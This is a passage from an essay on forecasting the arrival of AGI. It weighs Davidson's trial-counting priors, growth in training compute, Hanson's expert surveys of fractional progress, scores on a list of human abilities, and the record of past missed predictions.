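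With percentage trials, each new 1% takes longer than the last once a field stops growing. Davidson calculates that if the number of AI researchers grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed constant, someone using this method in 1956 should have given a 41% chance that AGI would take more than 1.2 million years. Counting calendar years instead, with the same starting odds, makes that chance about 1 in 4,000. The slowdown hardly affects forecasts for 2036, but it makes the long-run forecast depend heavily on when growth ends.

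He admits another weakness in all three ways of counting researchers. People tend to join a field when it is doing well, so rapid growth is a sign that earlier work succeeded, but the calculation uses the growth only to count attempts.

### Counting training compute

For computing power, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train an AI system. He would rather use the total compute in all AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

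He then roughly estimates how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research, using an OpenAI study of image recognition. The study found that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total number of researcher-years doubled about once in that period, so he counts five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research.

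With that exchange rate and starting odds of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. If one doubling of compute were worth as much as one doubling of research, the chances would be 13% and 22%. If it took ten doublings of compute to match one doubling of research, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%.

Davidson's central estimate of 15% is higher than his preferred exchange rate alone would give, because he averages this method with three others that use guesses about the computation in a human brain or in evolution. Two of these ignore training runs that used less computation than a brain does in two weeks, which excludes almost all runs before 2020. The jump from 4% to 15% therefore comes partly from a later start date and partly from the growth of compute.

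### Twelve average years in five

Davidson's inputs let us measure recent compute growth in units of past growth. He assumes that the first training run, in 1956, used $1 of compute. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 powers of ten, and spending on the largest run had risen from $1 to $4.6 million, or 6.7 powers of ten. The compute used in the largest run therefore grew by about 17.7 powers of ten in 64 years, an average of 0.276 a year.

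Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations are about 1,700 times GPT-3's 3 × 10²³, a further rise of 3.2 powers of ten. That rise took five years, but would have taken nearly twelve at the average rate before 2020 of 0.276 powers of ten a year.

The true figure could be somewhat higher, because developers often keep their training computation secret and a larger run than Grok 4's may have gone unrecorded. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters when someone would pass 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train Claude Mythos, which would make the rise equal to about 13 average years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026,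 estimates that the trend in training computation among the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is equal to 14.5 average years.

The result is not very sensitive to errors in these estimates. Epoch AI labels its compute figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer has disclosed. A tenfold error in the figure for Grok 4 would change the result by less than four average years.

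The same data suggest that most training compute has been used since 2020. If each of the 11 models above 10²³ operations in 2020 had used as much compute as GPT-3, together they would have used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 alone used about 150 times that. Even if all the smaller systems since 1956 had used ten times as much as those 11 combined, Grok 4 would still account for 93% of the combined total. Including the other models trained since 2020 raises the post-2020 share further. If total training compute has grown in line with the largest models, about 99.99% of it was used after 2020.

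By that number, seventy years of failure count as only six. But treating every operation as an equal attempt leads to the strange conclusion that, once there have been enough failures for the starting odds to stop mattering, the chance of the total number of operations growing 10,000-fold without producing AGI is 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who counted this way in 2020 would have been almost certain that AGI would exist by now. That forecast would have been wrong unless Greg Brockman is right that AGI has arrived.

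She could avoid this by starting with much lower odds, which would mean assuming that AGI probably needed far more compute than anyone had used. But with compute growing fivefold a year, as it is now, her probability that AGI had arrived would then rise from 10% to 90% in less than three years. She would need to know the required compute quite precisely to justify that. Counting percentages avoids both problems, which is a good reason to treat the recent rise as 12 to 15 average years rather than nearly the whole history of the field.

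### What training runs cost

Davidson's assumption of $100 million in 2036 was conservative, as he said. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. xAI's vague public statements leave the size of the run very uncertain, but the true cost would have to be at most about a fifth of the estimate to fall within Davidson's conservative case.

| Training run | Cost | Operations | Rise since GPT-3, in average years before 2020 |
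|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | 3 × 10²³ | 0 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| Davidson's conservative case (2036) | $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| Davidson's aggressive case (2036) | $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 23 |

The conservative case assumed that compute growth would slow, with 16 calendar years bringing as much growth as 12 average years. AI developers achieved almost that much growth in about five years.

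His aggressive case no longer looks extreme. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, while its *Data on AI Models* gives 2.4. At these rates, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the cost of the largest run would pass $1 billion, the figure on which his overall 8% estimate is based, during 2026 and reach $100 billion between late 2029 and late 2031.

Such growth can't last long after that. If costs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year for ten more years, a $490 million training run would cost about $135 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

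Larger spending figures show how much companies have committed to AI, but not all of that spending should be counted as attempts to build AGI. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected the biggest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during 2026. Some of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, and many of the chips will serve customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

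Davidson also thought that no one would spend $100 billion on a training run unless earlier runs had produced promising and profitable results. If so, a forecaster who sees spending approach that level learns how many trials there have been and also that people with a lot of money at stake believe the earlier ones went well.

### Whether more compute has bought more progress

However, a bigger training run is not necessarily a better attempt. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

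GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 added no trials under Davidson's definition. But Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. It also thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. The compute used in the largest training run is a proxy for total research compute, and it seems to have become a less accurate one.

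These cases are evidence against measuring effort by the largest run, but much weaker evidence that extra effort is wasted. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Models without that kind of training improved by 6 points a year. Training compute has grown by about five times a year since 2020, so its growth alone doesn't explain the faster gains. The index's scale is arbitrary, so a 14-point gain doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer by any particular amount. But if returns to research were collapsing, we would expect the index to rise more slowly.

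Counting each fixed percentage increase in compute as a trial also allows for diminishing returns. This method treats a 1,700-fold increase in compute as 12 average years of progress, so it doesn't assume that AI has become 1,700 times better. To undermine it, critics would have to show that equal percentage increases now bring less progress than they used to.

Counting growth in compute instead of calendar years raises the forecast modestly. In a typical field, total research doubles in about 16.5 years at 4.3% growth. Since Davidson treats that doubling as equivalent to five doublings of compute, each tenfold rise in compute counts as about 11 typical years. With starting odds of 1 in 300, the rise in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 had a 6.7% chance of producing AGI, compared with 1.6% if we count the six calendar years. If that rise did not produce AGI, and the largest training run reaches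 Davidson's aggressive case by 2036, the chance of AGI during the remaining rise is about 6%. That is more than double the 2.6% from counting calendar years, but far below the even chance that Demis Hassabis's forecast implies for the next three years.

Counting compute also changes the years in which AGI seems most likely to arrive. Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030. Suppose compute grows fivefold each year until then, and afterwards by only 49% a year, the rate at which AI chips have been improving for a given price. By the same calculation, the annual chance of AGI would be about 1.4% through 2030 and about 0.3% afterwards. A calendar-year count gives nearly the same annual chance throughout, about 0.27%, because it doesn't account for the possibility that spending might stop growing.

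## Estimating how much of the distance has been covered

Years, researchers and compute all measure how hard people have tried to build AGI, but not how close they have come. A forecaster with a view on that can divide the progress so far by the time it took and assume that the same speed will hold. If researchers covered a share *f* of the distance in *T* years, they moved at *f*/*T* a year, and the rest of the distance will take them

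*T*(1 − *f*)/*f*

more years. A hiker who has walked a quarter of a trail in two hours has six hours to go.

Unlike the length of a trail, the distance to AGI is unknown. When the share covered so far is small, a slight change in the estimate of that share greatly changes the predicted time remaining. If researchers covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, they have 380 years left at the same pace, and if they covered 10%, they have 180. Two experts could easily differ by five percentage points without thinking they disagreed, yet their predicted dates would be two centuries apart.

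### Robin Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, one of the reviewers of Davidson's framework, worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI and considered what had changed. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes the most impressive demonstration there, a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges considered 27% of its sentences true, which Hanson thought was good given how hard the problem was.

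He guessed that his own area of AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If that was typical, he wrote, human-level AI was probably a century or more away at the current pace, and possibly "a great many centuries". He called this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on past progress rather than a theory of how to build AI.

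Over the next five years, Hanson asked other experts he met the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects their answers. The table shows some of them, with the dates the formula gives.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Over 100% | Before 1993 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
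| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | 2394 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | After 3994 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier, because researchers can always redefine a field in hindsight around whatever has worked since. But his sample was only about fifteen people he happened to meet, and some of them may have found it hard to give a percentage. Peter Norvig's reply described progress clearly but doesn't yield a value of *f*. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, while deeper question answering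 still had far to go.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) calculates a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392, for Hanson's respondents. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same date. Hanson still held much the same view in 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

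### A larger sample and a much shorter wait

In 2016 AI Impacts included Hanson's question in a survey of machine learning researchers, as an alternative to asking directly for a date. Each researcher said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding the four that put the area already at or beyond human level.

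The median wait was 36 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2056. This wait is about a tenth as long as the one Hanson's sample implied. The 2056 date matches the median that researchers in the same survey gave when asked directly for a date. However, the match carries less weight because the survey asked for dates in several ways, and the answers to the other versions matched less closely.

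When AI Impacts showed Hanson the comparison, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts limit its sample in the same way. Only eight of its respondents had that much experience, and their median wait was 142 years. The median was 86 years for the 38 with at least ten years of experience, and 24 years for the 69 with less than ten.

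Hanson was right that experience mattered, but it is not clear whose answers deserve more trust. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case veterans are averaging in many slow years that newcomers never saw. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. Another possibility is that people say something like 10% whatever period they have in mind. A researcher who says 10% after five years implies a wait of another 45 years, and one who says it after twenty years implies another 180, even if neither has thought carefully about the percentage.

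Another result suggests that many respondents had not. Answers from those who described their area as machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named a narrower area. Yet the whole field ought to take at least as long to reach human level as a typical branch, because its branches should have reached that level by the time the whole field does.

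### When progress speeds up

The formula assumes a steady pace, but 67% of the researchers in the 2016 survey said progress in their area had sped up while they worked in it. Nine of Hanson's respondents commented on the pace, and four of them reported acceleration. All four spoke to him in 2014 or later, after neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests.

If the total distance covered instead doubles every five years, going from 5% to 100% takes about 4.3 doublings, or 22 years. The table compares this with a steady pace.

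| Share covered in the past 20 years | Years left at a steady pace | Years left if the total doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,980 | 38 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 22 |
| 10% | 180 | 17 |
| 20% | 80 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 |

If the share of the distance covered doubles at regular intervals, Mitchell's figure of 5% in 2012 implies AGI in 2034 instead of 2392. The exact share matters much less, since 5% and 10% are only one doubling apart. But the forecaster has to know the doubling time. If it is ten years, going from 5% to 100% would take 43 years.

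Experts watching a field like this would give discouraging answers until shortly before it reached human level. Ten years before that point, they would correctly say that the field had come only a quarter of the way. But they would also easily notice that half of the progress so far had come in the past five years. The people Hanson asked about acceleration in 2012 had not noticed any, so a steady pace was a reasonable assumption on the evidence he had then.

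The falling price of compute is still a reason to doubt it. By Davidson's figures, the price fell by 11 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, or about 3.4 powers of ten every twenty years. If twenty years of falling prices took a field 5% of the way, the remaining 95% would take nineteen more such periods. By then the same money would buy about 10⁶⁵ times as much compute. That is vastly more than evolution could have needed to produce the human brain, and far more than physics seems to allow.

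A defender of the long forecasts can reply that compute was never the obstacle, a view the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop held. If so, we can't use the price of compute to estimate the distance left. This reply was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because much of the progress since then has come from training larger models on more data. It seems more likely that equal increases in compute do not cover equal shares of the distance, and that most of the visible progress comes late.

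### What happened in the subfields

Language provides the clearest test of the old answers. At the pace Cardie reported in 2013, natural language processing would reach human level in 2093, and Kautz's 2016 answer for language implied 2196. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in a set of tests comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult. Even if those tests are easier than what Cardie and Kautz had in mind, it is hard to believe that the field was then still 68 years from the goal, let alone 171.

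Critics of Hanson's method were making this point by the early 2020s. One of them gave a language model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used to study analogy, such as working out what *ijk* becomes if *abc* becomes *abd*. The model solved nine. Letter-string puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, but researchers had spent decades on them. If progress had been steady, the subfield should have been about 7% of the way to human level.

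Other subfields are harder to judge. Meese studies human vision, so the 5% may refer to how well scientists understand human sight rather than to what machines can see. Some roboticists might still find Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping reasonable, but it matters less here because AGI only has to do cognitive tasks. Language models now write fluent explanations of almost anything, but it is unclear whether Husfeldt meant this, since an explanation can be easy to understand without accurately describing how a system reached its answer.

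These cases show that forecasts assuming a steady pace can be wrong by a century or more, even when the person estimating the share of the distance covered knows the field well. Hanson's precaution makes this error harder to explain away. Translation and question answering were already central to language research in the 1990s, so critics did not have to redefine the field to find the progress. However, these cases do not refute a forecast of several centuries for AGI.

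The low percentages can still be defended. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success makes the whole problem look bigger. When AI systems learned to write essays and pass the bar exam, people discovered how much of human ability those tasks leave out. If so, language may have been a smaller part of the distance than it seemed, and the experts' estimate of 5% may even have been too high. But this also means that the experts didn't know the total distance, so their estimates of the share covered can't be used to work out when AGI will arrive.

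### Scoring models against a list of human abilities

One way to avoid relying on experts' impressions is to fix the total distance in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. This standard is less demanding than requiring an AI to do virtually any cognitive task, and it leaves out cost. The paper scores a model on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total score of 100% means AGI.

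| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
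| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the series omits the systems at the centre of the current dispute about AGI.

The formula's answer depends on where the count begins. If AI research took 67 years to reach GPT-4's 27%, the formula puts 100% another 181 years away, in 2204. Using 69 years and GPT-5's 57% instead leaves 52 years, with 100% in 2077. Less than two and a half years of progress therefore moved the estimate 127 years earlier. A straight line through the two models' scores alone, from March 2023 to August 2025, reaches 100% in early 2029. If the score instead grows by the same percentage each year, it reaches 100% in the middle of 2027.

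The later start makes more sense, since AI advanced more slowly in the 1970s than it does now. Even so, the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a poor guide to later progress. GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on storing memories, retrieving them or speed, and these three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks. Ten of the 30 points it gained were for reading, writing and mathematics, where it already has full marks. To stay on the line, later models would have to improve most in the abilities where GPT-5 showed no measured improvement.

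A total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If we took that literally and scored each model by its weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the formula would give no date because it would divide by zero.

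But models can gain an ability soon after scoring close to zero on a test of it. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By the formula, the rest of the distance should have taken about 230 times as long as the first 0.43%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September.

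Even Astra's share depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, traces the 62.7% to ARC Prize's harness and a score of 99.9% to OpenAI's. The first figure implies that the remaining distance should take more than half as long as the distance covered, and the second implies that it should take almost no time. AGI Society also notes that ARC Prize itself cautions against treating top marks on the test as proof of AGI.

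In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the ten abilities more carefully by asking what it would take to close each gap. Khoja was one of Hendrycks's co-authors. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close gaps like this one. They are less sure about long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

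Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he said that newer models had made him more confident. His median is close to the date from the straight line, but his reason for it goes beyond the line. No model can score above 95% without earning more than half the points for storing long-term memories, so his forecast depends on a breakthrough that can't be predicted from the past scores. Anyone who doubts that this breakthrough is coming should reject the forecast, however fast the total score has been rising.

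### One share for uneven abilities

AGI has to do virtually any cognitive task, so its arrival date depends on the abilities that take longest to develop. Averaging progress across abilities can therefore make AGI look much closer than it is. Suppose that in ten years AI covered 90% of the distance on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and 30% on open-ended tasks. The average is 60%, which suggests about seven more years at the same pace, but the open-ended tasks would take about 23.

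AI Impacts had to make a choice of this kind to turn its survey into a date, and it assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Applied to the answers from Hanson's respondents, that assumption gives 2392. Requiring the slowest subfield to reach human level would give a date after 5997, while the fastest had reached it before Hanson asked. The same answers can therefore give almost any date, depending on which subfields AGI needs.

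The argument about how much is left now centres on the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes a similar result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

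A plausible cause is the way models are trained. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research question is worth asking.

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) replies that AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still improve quickly at them. The nonprofit Redwood Research compares the grades that experts and AI models give to more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd concludes that AI is only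 a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and a gap can widen while both sides improve. The dispute is over how long open-ended work will lag, which a single figure for the share of the distance covered can't settle. If the legal results kept improving at a steady pace, they would reach full marks in the first half of 2030. That date is unreliable given how suddenly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, though we shouldn't assume that every test will see such a sudden rise. Legal work and research also involve judgements that a score may miss, so a model could get full marks and still be worse than a good lawyer.

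Progress on one kind of task may also change how fast AI improves at others. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If every ability improved twice as fast from now on, the formula's predicted wait would halve. If only programming and mathematics improved faster, the average share would rise more quickly, but AGI would arrive no sooner, because the open-ended tasks would still take as long.

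## What decades of missed predictions show

Experts who estimated how far their fields had come were often badly wrong, and experts who named a date for AGI have an even worse reputation. Many people use that reputation to argue against today's forecasts. They say that since the 1950s experts have kept predicting AGI in about twenty years, and that those dates have passed without it. In their view, forecasts that AGI will come soon rest on the same kind of judgement and deserve little trust. Some also conclude that AGI must be far off.

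Some predicted dates for AGI have passed without its arrival, but experts did not say "twenty years" nearly as consistently as people who make this argument assume. Even if they had, the argument's conclusion would not follow.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that the chess prediction came true only in 1997, forty years after the lecture, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. AI has proved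 important theorems by now, though people could argue about which was first.

None of these four predictions was about AGI. Simon and Newell did expect machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but they gave no date, saying only that it would happen "in a visible future".

Simon came closer to giving a date for AGI in a 1960 essay, where he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same essay, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating machinery on rough ground and dealing with customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's predictions about work "hold up remarkably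 well". But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, which leaves people with some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. He may therefore have meant his sentence literally, in which case he was wrong. Even so, it was not a prediction of AGI as defined here, because he did not claim that machines would do all this work as cheaply as people.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which suggests a date in the 1990s. American Heritage (2001) quotes him in 1982 calling the problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

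Minsky's most extreme quotation probably should not count as a missed prediction. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article, quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying this. A researcher who worked on the robot in the article said that Darrach wrote about demonstrations without having seen them. The article also misstates Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

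The mathematician I. J. Good made clearer predictions than either Simon or Minsky. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 he had postponed his date by fifteen years, and the new range still ended in 2004 without AGI.

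### Cautious predictions from the same years

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, was much less optimistic. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated neural networks. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky and John McCarthy tried to convince John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do much more. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

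In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". He may have been more optimistic earlier. According to one account, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

The best evidence of ordinary expert opinion at the time is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Donald Michie published in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later. Fifty years passed in 2022, so about three fifths were too early, but the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median answer at fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. Michie wrote that nobody had an objective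 basis for such forecasts.

This poll came after some of the early disappointments, so researchers may have been more hopeful in 1960, when nobody surveyed them. Still, it suggests that the famous predictions were not typical. According to Muehlhauser, most early publications on AI contained no predictions about how fast the field would move. People who expected little progress also had less reason to publish a date.

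Muehlhauser also thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose criticisms of the AI methods of the day now look largely correct. Dreyfus reached his conclusions by examining those methods. The field was nine years old, so he had no long record of failure to rely on.

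### Ninety-five dated predictions

The most cited study of such predictions is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. This sometimes took judgement, since "within a hundred years" could mean a range with its midpoint fifty years away or a deadline a hundred years away.

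Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups preferred dates about twenty years away. They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

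Even on these figures, about two thirds of the predictions were outside the range that experts supposedly always choose. Only 15 of the 95 had already failed. The long history of missed dates contains few published predictions, though people repeat some of them very often.

The comparison between experts and others also rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala seem to have misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error.

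Armstrong redid part of the analysis using AI Impacts' classification of the predictors. The table combines his percentages with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
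| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups no longer look alike, though some contain only a handful of people. AGI researchers may have been more optimistic because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to work on AGI. We can't tell which from the table. People who volunteered predictions also gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people are more likely to announce surprising views.

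### Why the failures all look alike

Armstrong and Sotala also suspected that recent predictions shared the flaws of the 15 failed ones, because the failed predictions had much the same range of waiting times as the full set. AI Impacts disputes this conclusion. A prediction cannot fail until its date has passed, so failed predictions should have shorter waiting times than predictions in general. Suppose that in 1990 ten people expected AI in ten years, ten in twenty years and ten in fifty. By 2012 the first twenty would have been wrong, but nobody could yet judge the last ten. If failed predictions do not have shorter waiting times, predictors must have changed their habits over time, which weakens the case for treating new predictions like old ones.

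AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. But all six predictions from before 1980 had waiting times shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

The same bias affects the everyday argument. Until AGI arrives, a predicted date can be proven too early but never too late. Even if predictions were right on average, with half too early and half too late, every prediction settled before AGI arrived would have been too early. The fact that every settled prediction has been too early is therefore no evidence that predictors are biased.

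Experts have not continuously predicted that AGI was near, either. Muehlhauser puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. The search behind the dataset found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, and in 1984 senior researchers were already warning of an "AI winter". About 70% of the dataset's 65 predictions come from three small groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A search among different people might have found quite different dates.

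### What a false alarm can prove

The record shows that confident expert judgement about AGI was unreliable. Simon, Minsky and Good knew as much about AI as anyone, and they were wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to do well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, and that predicting AGI meets neither condition. They conclude that we should be much more uncertain about any date for AGI, including late ones.

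Decades of missed predictions do not imply that AGI is far away. Suppose experts are just as likely to predict that AGI is near when it isn't as when it is. We should then ignore their predictions and keep our earlier estimate, such as the 12% chance in the next ten years from Laplace's rule. Their predictions would be a reason to go below 12% only if experts were less likely to make them when AGI was near, and it is hard to see why they would be.

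If experts' predictions are even slightly informative, they should raise the estimate. Suppose experts would predict imminent success in nine out of ten decades that end in AGI and in one out of three that do not. A new round of predictions would raise the estimate from 12% to about 27%. The one out of three is roughly what Muehlhauser's history suggests, and the nine out of ten is a guess, but the estimate rises whenever such predictions are more common in decades that end in AGI than in those that do not. The absence of AGI is separate evidence, and Davidson found that by 2020 it could justify lowering the chance of AGI by 2036 only to a little under 5%.

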